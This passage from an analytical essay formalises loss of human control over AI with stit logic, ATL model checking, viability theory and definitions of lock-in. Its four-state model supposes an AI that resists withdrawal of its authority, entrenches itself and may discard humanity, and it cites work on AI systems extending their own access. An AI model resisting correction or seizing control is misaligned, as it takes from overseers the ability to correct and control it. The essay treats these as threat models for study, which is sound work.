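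The distinction matters in DEPENDENT. A parliament might still have the legal power to revoke an AI system's authority, in the sense that a valid vote would revoke it, even though nobody could make the system comply. The conditional "if parliament validly votes to revoke the authority, it is revoked" would remain true even if parliament could no longer meet, because it is true if no vote ever happens. Reading the statutes therefore cannot establish that people are able to take their authority back.

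### What a group can guarantee

Rong and Ding's formula for power covers one step, but preventing a catastrophe may require the right choice at every step from now on. ATL, which Rajeev Alur, Thomas Henzinger and Orna Kupferman introduced, uses strategies to handle such sequences of choices. Its models are called concurrent game structures. As Aruta, Malvone and colleagues (2026) explain in *A Neuro-Symbolic Approach to Strategy Synthesis for Strategic Logics*, such a structure lists the agents, the states, the basic statements true in each state, the actions open to each agent in each state, and the next state for every combination of actions. Every agent must have at least one action in every state, so the four-state table becomes a concurrent game structure if "none" is read as a single action, waiting.

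ATL replaces CTL's "on all paths" and "on some path" with an operator that names a group. Mogavero, Murano and colleagues (2017), in *Reasoning About Strategies*, give its meaning for the extended version of the logic, ATL*:

⟨⟨group⟩⟩ p is true in a state if the group's members have strategies such that, whatever strategies everyone else follows, p is true on the resulting path.

The group has to fix its strategies first, and those strategies must succeed however the other agents respond. If the group includes every agent, its strategies determine a single path, so the formula means "on some path". If the group is empty, nobody's actions are fixed, so the formula means "on all paths". Claims about what humanity can do fall between these two cases.

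In the next table, G and F mean "always" and "at some point", as before.

| Claim | SUPERVISED | DEPENDENT | ENTRENCHED | CATASTROPHE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A safe path exists: EG not-CATASTROPHE | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Humanity can guarantee safety: ⟨⟨humanity⟩⟩ G not-CATASTROPHE | yes | no | no | no |
| The AI can guarantee safety: ⟨⟨AI⟩⟩ G not-CATASTROPHE | yes | yes | yes | no |
| The AI can guarantee catastrophe: ⟨⟨AI⟩⟩ F CATASTROPHE | no | yes | yes | yes |
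| Humanity can guarantee a return to supervision: ⟨⟨humanity⟩⟩ F SUPERVISED | yes | no | no | no |
| The AI can guarantee a return to supervision: ⟨⟨AI⟩⟩ F SUPERVISED | yes | yes | yes | no |

Humanity loses its guarantee of safety when it extends AI authority, one step before entrenchment and at least two steps before catastrophe. That step is reversible by the EF test because a path back exists, but humanity can no longer ensure that the world takes it. For models too large to tabulate by hand, a standard procedure can compute the states in which a group still has such a guarantee.

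The last row shows that in DEPENDENT, the AI can guarantee that supervision returns, but only by first resisting and then giving up control. If it yielded instead, humanity might keep relying on it forever. The formula requires only that the path reach SUPERVISED at some point, so a temporary seizure of power counts as a way of restoring supervision. Excluding this would require adding "without passing through ENTRENCHED" to the goal.

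In DEPENDENT and ENTRENCHED, humanity cannot guarantee safety and the AI can guarantee catastrophe, but the first does not imply the second. Suppose an attacker can strike one of two power stations, a defender can guard one of them, and they choose at the same time. The defender cannot guarantee that the guarded station will be the one attacked, and the attacker cannot guarantee that it won't be. Similarly, an AI may be unable to guarantee catastrophe even when humanity cannot guarantee safety, and humanity's chance of preventing catastrophe may then be large enough to be worth pursuing.

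Stit and ATL give different information about the same moment. Suppose humanity is in SUPERVISED and is extending AI authority. In ATL, humanity can guarantee safety because it has a strategy that does so. In stit logic, humanity is seeing to it that the next state is DEPENDENT. The ATL formula depends only on the state, so it is true whatever humanity is about to do, whereas the stit formula also depends on which history is under way. We therefore need stit to determine who caused the loss of supervision, and ATL to determine whether there is still time to prevent it. For a single step, the two are closely related, since Rong and Ding's formula for power matches the ATL claim that an agent can guarantee p at the next state.

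In ATL, each new claim about ability lets the group choose a new strategy, so its earlier strategy doesn't bind it. If humanity always keeps supervision, ATL still counts the option to extend AI authority as available at every step. This resembles a policy that the next government can repeal. Mogavero and colleagues mention a variant with irrevocable strategies, which resembles a binding treaty because agents can be unable to abandon the strategy they chose earlier. If humanity had irrevocably adopted the strategy of keeping supervision, it would have lost the option to extend authority from the start.

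### Which humans?

The four-state model treats humanity as one player, so it leaves out a serious problem, which is that one developer acting alone could end supervision. Suppose instead that two developers each decide whether to keep supervision or extend AI authority, and that the world stays in SUPERVISED only if both keep supervision. Otherwise, the next state is DEPENDENT.

Together, the two developers can guarantee safety by always keeping supervision. Neither can do so alone, because the other may extend authority at any step. Adding developers makes this harder, because the group that can guarantee safety must include every developer who could end supervision. The members of that group may never have met, yet the claim that "humanity can still prevent it" may be true only of them acting together.

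Stit logic also assigns responsibility asymmetrically. If both developers keep supervision, they see to it together that supervision continues, but neither does so alone. If only one extends authority, that developer alone sees to it that supervision ends. If both extend authority, each sees to it that supervision ends, and each is responsible even though the other's choice would have been enough.

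John Horty's 2001 theory of obligation for stit logic can be applied to a developer that cannot guarantee safety alone. *Proof Theory and Decision Procedures for Deontic STIT Logics* (2024) calls it the most extensively studied such theory. It compares an agent's choices under each combination of choices that the others might be making at the same time. If only the next state matters and SUPERVISED is better than DEPENDENT, keeping supervision is better when the other developer keeps it and no worse when the other does not. Each developer therefore ought to keep supervision, but neither ought to see to it that supervision continues, because neither can. This result depends on what the developers value. If extending authority also brings profit, extending it is better for a developer whose rival is doing so anyway, and the comparison no longer determines what the developer ought to do.

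ATL also leaves out some of the difficulty of acting together. Suppose two developers must each choose between two equally safe technical standards, and catastrophe follows unless they choose the same one. Under ATL, the pair counts as able to guarantee safety, because both adopting the first standard would work, and so would both adopting the second. But if the developers cannot communicate, they may choose different standards. ATL requires only that a good joint plan exists, not that the members can agree on it or have reason to follow it.

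Strategy Logic, which Mogavero and colleagues study, makes some of these conditions explicit. For example, it can state that two agents have a *common* strategy, one that avoids failure when both follow it. Two developers could share a rule if both only had to keep supervision in place. They could not if safety required one to shut down its systems while the other kept running a service that people need, unless the rule specified which developer should do which. The drawback of this extra precision is that no algorithm can decide, for every formula of Strategy Logic, whether any model makes it true.

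### When nobody can tell which state it is

The guarantees so far assume that agents know what state they are in. The next example drops this assumption. An operator runs an AI system that is either COMPROMISED or SOUND, and the operator's instruments show the same readings in both states. If the system is compromised, only switching it off prevents a disaster. If it is sound, switching it off causes one, because essential services depend on it.

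| Actual state | Switch off | Keep on |
|---|---|---|
| COMPROMISED | disaster averted | disaster |
| SOUND | disaster | disaster averted |

In each state some action averts disaster, but no single action does so in both. With full information, the operator could follow the strategy "switch off if COMPROMISED, keep on if SOUND", but the two states look the same to the operator, who therefore cannot follow it. Versions of ATL for imperfect information, which Aruta and colleagues mention among ATL's extensions, allow only strategies that prescribe the same action in states an agent cannot distinguish. Under these versions, the operator cannot guarantee that disaster will be averted.

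The two verdicts differ in the order of "every" and "some". For every state there is some action that works, but no single action works in every state. People who argue that "we could always switch it off if we had to" can confuse the two without anyone noticing. Choosing the action by coin toss would avert disaster half the time in either state, but would not guarantee it. A test that distinguished the states would restore the operator's ability, provided it came in time and the AI system could not influence its result.

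The International AI Safety Report's phrase "no clear path to regaining control" has two readings on which a way back exists, and ATL can also express both. On the first, nobody has found the way back. A strategy may exist that would work with full information, but no strategy that people can follow given what they know would work. On the second, a person or group has found the way back and will not let others use it, so they can restore control but the rest of humanity cannot.

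A strategy can also be too complicated to carry out. Aruta and colleagues work with a version of ATL that allows only strategies up to a chosen level of complexity. In its simplest form, such a strategy is an ordered list of rules, each pairing a condition with an action. The agent follows the first rule whose condition is true, and the last rule covers all remaining situations. Emergency manuals often have this form. Raising the limit can give a group new abilities but never removes any. A group may therefore be able to prevent an outcome in principle but have no plan simple enough for an institution to follow.

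Searching for such plans takes a lot of computation because the number of candidates grows exponentially with the complexity limit. Aruta and colleagues had a language model, Qwen3-32B, propose strategies, which a verification program then checked. The combined method reached 92 per cent accuracy on their own benchmark of 4,211 problems. A single verified strategy proves that a group can prevent an outcome, but the language model's failure to find one does not prove that the group cannot, because that would require ruling out every strategy.

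### What the analysis of the EU AI Act formalised

*Logical Modalities within the European AI Act*, one of the few applications of stit logic to AI law, describes Lara Lawniczak's encoding of van Berkel and Lyon's logic, TDS, in a proof assistant. TDS combines stit with operators for time and obligation. The software proved most of TDS's axioms and refuted none, but it found no model that would confirm that the encoding was consistent. This is probably because it searches for finite models, while TDS has only infinite ones, since every moment has a later one and no moment is in its own future.

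*Logical Modalities within the European AI Act* therefore formalizes no provision of the Act in TDS. It formalizes part of Article 5, which prohibits certain AI practices, and some duties that arise when somebody has broken another duty, such as importers' duty to keep a high-risk system off the market if it does not comply with the Act. These formalizations use a logic of conditional obligation that does not represent agents' choices. Lawniczak also tried adding a "sees to it" operator to that logic, requiring only that whatever an agent sees to is true. This requirement does not describe the agent's alternatives, so the operator cannot express what the agent could have done instead. The experiments covered time only through the operators in TDS itself, and did not cover beliefs, exceptions or vague terms.

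The missing pieces include much of what a legal guarantee of control would need. Under the Act, a provider must correct, withdraw, disable or recall a high-risk system once the provider considers, or has reason to consider, that the system does not comply. The duty therefore begins at a point that depends on what the provider believes or should believe, which raises the same problem as the operator with uninformative instruments.

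The duty also assumes that the provider can still act. Under TDS's axiom that "ought implies can", an agent ought to see to something only if it has a choice that would ensure it. If one applied TDS to the Act, a provider that had lost every means of disabling its system would no longer have a duty to disable it, just when people most needed that duty. To avoid this, lawmakers would have to impose an earlier duty to preserve the ability to disable the system.

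### Guaranteed ability and being in control

Chin and colleagues define control as setting and reliably achieving attainable goals, and they also require that the goals not be "a foregone conclusion". People do not control the sunrise, because the sun will rise whatever they do. Deliberative stit adds a condition with the same effect to the basic version, in which an agent sees to everything already settled.

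Chin and colleagues' account also resembles ATL in some ways. An entity is in control of a goal if it has access to a *system* that can reliably achieve that goal, where a system may be anything from a thermostat to a government. ATL similarly requires that a suitable strategy exist. Their account also requires that the system have enough capacity to counteract disturbances from its environment, much as a winning strategy has to work whatever the other agents do.

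But they deny that anyone ever has absolute control, since no system can counteract every possible disturbance, and they say that how reliable control must be depends on context. An ATL guarantee, by contrast, allows no exceptions within the model, but it doesn't cover events the model leaves out. In the four-state model, humanity can guarantee safety starting from SUPERVISED only because the table doesn't include asteroids, wars or accidental releases of AI authority.

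The two accounts can conflict. Suppose the two developers could guarantee safety together but could never agree to adopt it as a goal. They have the ability in ATL's sense, but they are not in control by Chin and colleagues' definition, which requires being able to set goals. Under that definition, a group can lose control by being unable to come together and choose its goals. The definition also depends on what a system will do, not only on what it can do. A heating system that could warm a room in a blizzard, but whose settings never allow full power, lacks the capacity that counts. A government that would never use its off switch is in a similar position, though in ATL's sense it is still able to switch the system off.

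The opposite disagreement can arise in DEPENDENT. If the AI yielded in 999 of every 1,000 attempts to withdraw its authority, people could reasonably say they were able to restore supervision reliably, even though they would have no guarantee under ATL. A failure rate of one in 1,000 is reassuring if failures are accidents unrelated to the stakes, but much less so if the AI resists only when withdrawal would matter most. Chin and colleagues leave the extension of their account to game-theoretic situations for further work, and this example shows why that extension matters.

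## Finding the point of no return

SUPERVISED is the only one of the four states from which humanity can guarantee that catastrophe never happens. This model is small enough to check that by trying out the strategies. A larger model needs a procedure, and the standard one works backward from the catastrophe. Alur, Henzinger and Kupferman (2002) give it in *Alternating-Time Temporal Logic* as part of a general method for checking ATL formulas. One of their examples is a controller that must be able to stop a train from entering a gate without permission.

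### Working backward from the catastrophe

The procedure builds up a set of unsafe states:

1. Put CATASTROPHE in the set.
2. Check every state outside the set. Add it if, for each action humanity could take there, the AI has some reply that leads into the set.
3. Repeat step 2 with the larger set until a round adds nothing.

The states left over form the *safe region*, from which humanity can guarantee that the catastrophe never happens. Alur and colleagues get the same result by starting with all the acceptable states and deleting those from which the group cannot guarantee staying among the rest.

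| Round | Unsafe set at the start | State added | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | CATASTROPHE | ENTRENCHED | humanity can only wait, and the AI may discard humanity |
| 2 | CATASTROPHE, ENTRENCHED | DEPENDENT | whether humanity withdraws or continues, the AI may resist |
| 3 | CATASTROPHE, ENTRENCHED, DEPENDENT | none | if humanity keeps supervision, the AI has no move that ends it |

Only SUPERVISED remains outside the unsafe set. The procedure works because in any remaining state, humanity has an action after which no reply by the AI leads into the unsafe set. Otherwise, the procedure would have added that state. If humanity always takes such an action, the world stays in the safe region forever. Humanity can choose the action from the current state alone, without remembering earlier ones.

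From any state that the procedure did add, every move by humanity has a reply that leads to a state from an earlier round, and repeating such replies eventually leads to CATASTROPHE. A state's round number is how many steps humanity can be sure of holding out from there, which is one for ENTRENCHED and two for DEPENDENT.

The *point of no return* is the step at which a path leaves the safe region. Here it is the step from SUPERVISED into DEPENDENT, and any catastrophe comes at least two steps later. The name is slightly misleading, because some paths from DEPENDENT never reach catastrophe, and some paths lead back to SUPERVISED, so a path can pass the point of no return many times.

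Small changes to step 2 produce other sets. If a state qualifies whenever *some* human action has some reply leading into the set, the procedure also adds SUPERVISED, and the result is the set of all states from which catastrophe is possible. If a state qualifies only when *every* reply to every action leads into the set, the procedure stops at once with CATASTROPHE alone, because that is the only state in which catastrophe is inevitable.

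A fourth boundary surrounds the states from which the AI can force catastrophe. To find it, step 2 must require a single AI action that leads into the set whatever humanity does at the same time. In the four-state model this gives the same three states as before, because resisting works against both of humanity's choices in DEPENDENT. In other models it can give fewer, as in the earlier example of the two power stations, where neither side could be sure of success. Alur and colleagues point out that in turn-based games, where only one player has a choice in each state, if a group cannot guarantee an outcome, the remaining players can guarantee the opposite. Whether a model allows situations that nobody controls can therefore depend on whether its author lets the players move simultaneously.

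### Kokotajlo's date

In *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over* (2020), the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo uses "point of no return" less formally, to mean the day when "we AI risk reducers" lose the ability to significantly reduce the risk from AI. He introduced the idea because timelines often come up when people plan their careers, and a plan that takes fifteen years to produce results is of little use if the point of no return arrives in ten. Kokotajlo thinks it could arrive years before the milestones that forecasters usually discuss, such as the deployment of superhuman AGI or a doubling of world output within four years.

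The point of no return is a matter of degree, whereas a state is either in the safe region or not. One could make the notion more exact by comparing the probability of catastrophe if a group does nothing with the probability if it follows its best strategy. The point of no return would be the time at which the difference becomes too small to matter. A group that can reduce the risk from 40 per cent to 20 has not reached that point, but one that can only reduce it from 40 to 39 may have. The difference also vanishes when the danger has passed, so the definition has to add that the remaining risk is high.

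Kokotajlo's notion is also relative to particular actors, and he describes three ways their influence could end. In one, an unaligned superhuman AI is close to deployment, nobody knows how to align it, and other developers will soon replicate it. In another, narrow AI systems spread through the economy faster than safety research advances, and economic and political pressure prevents a change of course. In the third, AI tools for persuasion divide the public into entrenched factions, so that few people take the risk seriously.

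The third case shows how his date could come before humanity leaves the safe region. Humanity as a whole might still have a strategy that guarantees safety, but the people who want to follow it could no longer convince anyone else. His date could also come after humanity leaves the region. In DEPENDENT, humanity has no guarantee of safety, but if the AI would usually yield, trying to withdraw its authority might still reduce the risk a great deal.

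The safe region also depends on who is acting. In the earlier variant with two developers, running the procedure for one of them alone adds SUPERVISED in the third round, because its rival may extend AI authority. The safe region is then empty, so that developer had no guarantee even at the start.

### What it costs to compute

The calculation for the four-state model takes a minute by hand. In general, its difficulty depends on what the group's members can observe and remember.

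| What the group observes | Memory | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| the whole state | makes no difference | time proportional to the number of transitions times the length of the formula |
| part of the state | none | Δ₂ᴾ-complete: no fast general method unless P equals NP |
| part of the state, with one player in the group | perfect | exponential time (for turn-based games) |
| part of the state, with members who see different things | perfect | undecidable in general |

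The result for full information is from Alur and colleagues, who count one transition for each combination of choices in each state. The four-state model therefore has ten transitions: two in SUPERVISED, four in DEPENDENT, three in ENTRENCHED and one in CATASTROPHE. The running time is proportional to the number of transitions, but they warn that the number of states typically grows exponentially with the length of the system's description. A model built from 60 yes-or-no facts can have about 10¹⁸ states. A computer that processed a billion transitions a second would need at least 36 years to go through all the transitions in a model that size once, or about 40 trillion years if the model had 100 facts.

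Adding players also adds transitions. If thirty players have two choices each, a single state has more than a billion transitions. *On the Expressiveness and Complexity of ATL* contrasts these models with ordinary transition graphs in this respect. Programs such as MOCHA, an ATL checker, avoid listing states one by one by working with logical expressions that each represent a set of states. This helps when the model has a regular structure, but it does not remove the worst case.

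The backward procedure can give wrong answers when people cannot observe the whole state. For example, the operator described earlier could not tell whether an AI system was COMPROMISED or SOUND. The procedure would count both states as safe, although no single action averts disaster in both. *Strategic (Timed) Computation Tree Logic* (Arias, Jamroga and colleagues, 2023) reports that no adaptation of the backward method works for imperfect information.

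Another method, for agents without memory, is to guess a strategy that treats indistinguishable states alike, delete every transition that conflicts with it, and use ordinary CTL to check whether the catastrophe is still reachable. Checking one guess is quick, but there may be very many to check. An operator with two possible actions and 50 distinguishable readings has about 10¹⁵ strategies. In *Model Checking Abilities under Incomplete Information Is Indeed Δ₂ᴾ-complete*, Jamroga and Dix established exactly how hard this problem is, correcting an earlier statement of their own. It is among the hardest problems in Δ₂ᴾ, the class of problems that a computer could solve quickly if it could instantly learn whether at least one guess would pass such a check.

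Memory can partly make up for what people cannot observe. An operator who remembers that a system failed last week's audit knows more than one who sees only today's readings. But memory also makes the question harder to answer, because strategies can now depend on histories of any length. With a single player, one can run the backward procedure on sets of states that the player considers possible, instead of on individual states. Since n states can form up to 2ⁿ sets, this takes exponential time, and Alur and colleagues prove that for turn-based games no method that works in every case is fundamentally faster.

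If several members of the group see different things and remember everything, the problem becomes undecidable, meaning no algorithm gives the right answer for every model. Alur and colleagues stated this in 2002, citing a personal communication from Mihalis Yannakakis. Dima and Ţiplea published what they describe as the first formal proof in *Model-checking ATL under Imperfect Information and Perfect Recall Semantics is Undecidable* (2011).

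The proof starts from a Turing machine, a simple mathematical model of a computer, and constructs a finite game for three agents. The first two cooperate to stay out of an error state, and the third decides which branch the game follows. Each of the first two observes something the other does not. An agent must act the same way in situations it cannot tell apart, so its action on one branch commits it to the same action on another. The construction uses these commitments to make the branches behave like neighbouring cells of the machine's memory. The two agents can avoid the error state only by simulating the machine's computation correctly, step by step, and they can continue forever if and only if the machine never halts. No algorithm can decide for every Turing machine whether it halts, so none can decide for every such game whether the two agents can avoid the error state forever.

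The question that Dima and Ţiplea prove undecidable has the same form as ⟨⟨humanity⟩⟩ G not-CATASTROPHE, with "humanity" standing for two parties who know different things. More computing power would not make it decidable, because the game is already finite and has only three agents. Many individual models are still easy to solve. *Decidability results for ATL\*, with imperfect information and perfect recall* (Berthon, Maubert and Murano, 2018) also shows that the problem is decidable, though it may still take far too long to solve, when the players' observations are hierarchical, meaning that one can rank the players so that each sees everything the next one sees. A regulator with access to all of a laboratory's information would fit this pattern, but two rival laboratories that keep secrets from each other would not.

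The calculation with full information is still useful because it gives the latest possible point of no return. People who know everything could follow any strategy that they could follow while knowing little, so a state that is unsafe with full information is also unsafe with less.

### When change is gradual

Some quantities in arguments about AI change gradually, such as the share of decisions people delegate to it. *Viability theory*, which Jean-Pierre Aubin and his collaborators developed, deals with systems that change this way. *Operationalization of Topology of Sustainable Management to Estimate Qualitatively Different Regions* (Kittel, Koch and colleagues, 2017) sets out its two main concepts. The state x changes at a rate f(x, u), where u is a control that people can set. The *viability kernel* of a set of desirable states contains every state from which some choice of controls keeps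 the system in that set for ever. The *capture basin* of a target contains every state from which some choice of controls reaches the target in finite time.

Suppose, for illustration, that x is the share of important decisions delegated to AI. Left alone, it grows by 20 per cent a year, and people can take back at most six percentage points a year:

dx/dt = 0.2x − u, with u between 0 and 0.06

Suppose also that a share of up to 0.9 is acceptable. To hold the share steady, people have to take back 0.2x a year, which they can do only if x is at most 0.3. The viability kernel therefore runs from 0 to 0.3. If people first make their greatest effort when the share is 0.31, it still rises, slowly at first, and passes 0.9 after about 20 years. The share would be acceptable until then, but people could no longer stop it from eventually passing the limit.

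The viability kernel is the counterpart of the safe region only if nobody is working against the controller. A state is in the kernel if *some* course of controls succeeds from there while everything else follows a fixed law. If one player chose all the moves in the four-state model, the kernel would contain every state except CATASTROPHE.

Kittel and colleagues compute kernels with the Saint-Pierre algorithm, which replaces the continuous states with a finite grid and approximates the system's motion between grid points. Large models are again a problem because they need too many grid points. With 100 grid points per variable, three variables give a million points and ten give 10²⁰.

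### Shelters, glades and lakes

A viability kernel includes both states that stay acceptable by themselves and states that people must work forever to keep acceptable. Jobst Heitzig and colleagues proposed a classification in 2016 that separates the two, and Kittel and colleagues, including Heitzig, restated it in terms of viability theory. They developed it for managing the Earth system, not for AI. Their example is a model of atmospheric carbon, economic output and knowledge about renewable energy, in which people can intervene by lowering growth or promoting an energy transition.

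The classification separates the *default*, what happens if nobody intervenes, from *management*. The table lists its main regions and the corresponding values from the delegation example.

| Region | Definition | Share delegated to AI |
|---|---|---|
| Shelter | conditions stay desirable for ever without management | 0 |
| Manageable region | conditions can stay desirable for ever, if necessary through permanent management | 0 to 0.3 |
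| Glade | management can lead to a shelter without leaving desirable conditions | between 0 and 0.3 |
| Lake | management can keep conditions desirable for ever, but the way to a shelter leads through undesirable ones | none |
| Backwater | management can keep conditions desirable for ever, but no shelter is reachable | exactly 0.3 |
| Trench | desirable conditions are no longer reachable | above 0.9 |

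A trench amounts to strict lock-in of undesirable conditions. Shares between 0.3 and 0.9 fall in the scheme's "abyss", where conditions are still desirable but cannot stay that way.

Humanity's guarantee in SUPERVISED depends on always choosing to keep supervision, but the four-state model does not specify what happens if people stop making that choice. The scheme classifies SUPERVISED differently depending on the answer. If supervision continues by default, SUPERVISED is a shelter. If competition would extend AI authority whenever people stopped resisting it, SUPERVISED is a backwater, because humanity would have to keep resisting for ever and could never reach a state that is safe without effort. The backward procedure gives the same result in both cases, although most people would much prefer to live in the first.

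In a lake, people face what Kittel and colleagues call the *lake dilemma*. They can keep conditions desirable by managing them for ever, or accept a period of undesirable conditions to reach a shelter. For example, a society might be able to keep its AI systems safe only by monitoring them constantly. It could instead rebuild its hospitals, power grids and supply chains to work without those systems. That would mean years of shortages and avoidable deaths, but afterwards nobody would have to monitor anything.

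The mathematics does not determine whether permanent management or the passage to the shelter is better. Permanent management spares people the shortages, and by the definition of a lake it can succeed, but only if every later generation keeps it up. If monitoring had a 0.5 per cent chance of failing disastrously each year, the chance of at least one failure within a century would be about 39 per cent. A route to the shelter also exists by definition, but a society might lose its way or give up halfway, after enduring much of the hardship.

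In some lakes the choice has a deadline, which makes it a *pressing* lake dilemma. Suppose that the last people who know how to run a hospital without AI will retire in ten years, and that their knowledge can't be replaced. Until then the society can still choose the hard way out. After that it is in a backwater, where monitoring can still keep conditions good but must never stop. Delaying the decision beyond that point would commit the society to permanent management, even if nobody intended it.

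### The state of vulnerability

*The Loss of Control Playbook* recommends something close to permanent management, though it doesn't use viability theory. Stix and colleagues say that society is in a *state of vulnerability* when a sufficiently capable AI system has, or could get for itself, enough resources, access and permissions to cause loss of control once a *catalyst* triggers it. The catalyst may be misalignment, meaning that the system's goals differ from what people intended, or a "pure malfunction", meaning a fault without any such difference. Their example of a pure malfunction comes from the era of GPT-2 and GPT-3, when users asked what a rare string of characters referred to and the model explained the word "distribute" instead.

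They expect society to reach this state of vulnerability because companies and governments gain by giving AI systems wider permissions in more important settings, or because a system might extend its own access. They then argue that the state is likely to end in loss of control, since avoiding that would require that no catalyst ever occur while the system is in service. Even if researchers solved misalignment, nobody could prove in advance that a system would never malfunction, and each change in its abilities or surroundings creates a new chance of failure. If society reaches the state of vulnerability, they recommend "perennial suspension", which means keeping loss of control from ever happening through safeguards such as testing, monitoring, limits on what the systems can affect, and emergency plans.

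The argument moves too quickly from "nobody can rule this out" to "this is likely". Stix and colleagues justify this step with the precautionary principle, which guides action under uncertainty but provides no evidence about the odds. They also say that most of the pathways they mapped end in loss of control. Counting pathways does not give a probability, for the same reason that counting two catastrophic pairings out of 24 did not give one in the four-state model. They deliberately offer no numerical estimate of the risk.

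Repetition could supply the missing step, because a constant yearly risk makes disaster almost certain eventually, as in the earlier one per cent example. This requires the yearly chance to stay above some fixed level. If it started at one per cent and halved every year as safeguards improved, the total chance would never exceed two per cent, however long society remained vulnerable. Having more systems also raises the risk. If each of 100 systems had an independent two per cent chance of failing disastrously during its service life, the chance of at least one such failure would be about 87 per cent. The argument therefore depends on whether safeguards improve faster than new systems and new uses add to the danger, which is an empirical question.

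The conclusion that loss of control is likely also depends on what counts as a catalyst. By the definition of vulnerability, a catalyst is enough to cause loss of control. But some of the malfunctions that nobody can rule out are trivial, such as explaining a word wrongly. If any malfunction would be enough, the conclusion is plausible, but only an extraordinarily fragile society would be vulnerable. A vulnerable society is easier to imagine if only certain rare malfunctions would be enough, but then the fact that all software has faults doesn't show that loss of control is likely.

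Perennial suspension contradicts Stix and colleagues' definition of suspended loss of control, which is a situation in which loss of control *will* occur but hasn't yet. In the notation used earlier, the definition requires F loss of control on a path, while perennial suspension would require G not-loss of control on the same path. The natural repair is to allow for a case their argument omits, in which a catalyst occurs and the safeguards contain it. A society could then be vulnerable, experience many malfunctions and never lose control. If the safeguards could contain every catalyst, the society would be in the manageable region. If they could contain only most of them, it would be outside the safe region, and perennial suspension might last, but wouldn't be guaranteed to.

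Even if the argument succeeds, its conclusion is weaker than it may sound, because Stix and colleagues count as loss of control both "strict" cases, such as human extinction, and "bounded" ones, which do great damage but can be contained, perhaps with great sacrifice. A bounded case eventually happening somewhere is much more plausible than a strict one. The argument also assumes that society stays vulnerable, but people might manage to take permissions back, as they do in the four-state model when they withdraw from DEPENDENT and the AI yields.

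Their first recommendation is to avoid the state of vulnerability altogether, though they doubt that economic and strategic pressures will allow it. The case for it doesn't depend on loss of control being likely, because entering DEPENDENT ends humanity's guarantee even if the AI would almost never resist.

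## Lock-in as persistence and as a fall in uncertainty

In DEPENDENT, humanity has no guarantee of safety, whether the AI would resist one attempt in three or one in a million. The difference matters to anyone deciding whether to extend AI authority, but the definitions so far cannot capture it, because they depend only on which paths exist. Most people who write about the long-term future define lock-in with probabilities instead. Some require that an existing feature of the world be likely to last, while others require that the future has become much easier to predict.

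### Features that last

The simplest definition of this kind counts a feature as locked in over a long period if it stays within agreed error bounds throughout. The bounds are needed because hardly anything stays exactly the same. The pyramids of Giza have lost many stones in about 4,500 years, but they are still recognisably the same pyramids. Historians can apply this definition to any feature they can measure, but only in retrospect, and it includes features that persisted by luck. If a weak government survived ten coups by chance, its rule would count as locked in for those years, although nobody could have relied on it at the start.

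Stating the definition in terms of probability makes it forward-looking. The Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of an argument by the philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill describes "persistent states", such as human survival and human extinction, which tend to last a long time once they come about. In a 2023 interview with the newsletter Future Matters, Lukas Finnveden similarly defined a property of the world as locked in if it will very probably hold for a very long time. He calls this "predictable stability".

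Finnveden did not want lock-in to depend on anyone's beliefs, because people can be wrong, but he was also wary of fully objective probabilities. He, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman therefore used what they called "pseudo-objective" probabilities in their 2023 Forethought paper. These are the probabilities that an observer would assign after seeing the histories of millions of civilisations like ours. This observer would know far more than we do, but would still treat some things as random, such as the weather and the exact DNA of future people.

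This lets people express two kinds of doubt about an institution. One person may be unsure whether the observer would consider it stable. Another may be sure that the observer would give it a 50 per cent chance of lasting. More research could remove the first person's doubt, but the second would have to wait to see whether the institution lasts.

An institution can also be stable against some kinds of change but not others. For example, a constitution might be safe from coups and foreign armies while citizens could still amend it by vote. Finnveden and his colleagues think such an institution could be good if it could change only in ways that people endorse, such as through voting or moral reflection.

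### Uncertainty that falls

The formal definition in Forethought's 2023 paper differs from the one in the interview. A feature of the long-term future becomes locked in at a particular time if there is notable uncertainty about how it will turn out in the long run before that time, and significantly less afterward, with far fewer possibilities having a non-trivial probability. One example is human extinction. Another is many independent groups leaving Earth in different directions, after which nobody could ever coordinate them.

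A case can meet one definition but not the other. If everybody had always known that a monarchy would last, it would be predictably stable, but uncertainty about its survival would never have fallen. Conversely, suppose a treaty settles today that one country will govern the world from 2100. Uncertainty about the future government falls today, although that government doesn't exist yet.

The paper focuses mainly on *global value lock-in*, which combines the two ideas. Before lock-in, powerful actors might come to hold any of many different values. After it, they all hold values from a much smaller set, and it is very unlikely that any powerful actor will adopt values from outside that set. The set can contain more than one system of values, so two rival empires with opposed ideologies would qualify if neither would ever change its own.

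Neither definition implies that lock-in is bad. In the interview with Future Matters, Finnveden describes a democratic society whose members are open-minded but have already considered every argument they could think of. The society counts as locked in because its members are unlikely to change their minds. A world in which a small group seizes power and immediately imposes its favourite values also counts. Finnveden concludes that his definition does not distinguish good futures from bad ones. Whether a high probability of lock-in is alarming therefore depends on what one expects to be locked in.

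### Could not, or would not

MacAskill, who wrote Forethought's 2025 essay on path-dependence, objects to defining lock-in as a state that society cannot leave, because the rulers mentioned earlier could change their society but never do. Finnveden and his colleagues have a similar worry about AI systems designed to be averse to certain changes. MacAskill's essay extends this worry to whole populations. After AGI, a dictator might design citizens who support the regime, and then not need to watch them.

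The distinction between "could not" and "would not" matters, however, because persuasion can work only on rulers who are able to change course. ENTRENCHED could have two versions, one in which the AI can give up control but is certain not to, and one in which it cannot. Every definition based only on the probabilities of outcomes treats them alike. The logics of ability distinguish them, so people looking for a remedy need those logics as well.

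MacAskill is also dissatisfied with defining lock-in as persistence alone. One difficulty is that the definition depends on how much detail is used to describe a society. A coarse description would count even a pleasant, free society as locked in if it lasted for thousands of years. His more important objection is that persistence overlooks moments that determine how things ultimately turn out. For example, either the United States or China might become dominant after somebody builds superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) that does what its developers intend. The winner's system of government might change so much over the following centuries that no obvious feature persists, yet which country won could still affect how well the distant future goes.

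He therefore prefers the term *persistent path-dependence*. An effect counts if it could easily have failed to occur, will last for a meaningful fraction of civilisation's lifetime, and changes how good we should expect the long-term future to be. These conditions correspond to contingency, persistence and significance in a framework that MacAskill, Thomas and Vallinder published in 2022. There, a feature's significance is its average value per unit of time, its persistence is how long it lasts, and its contingency concerns how much of the resulting value depended on a particular decision.

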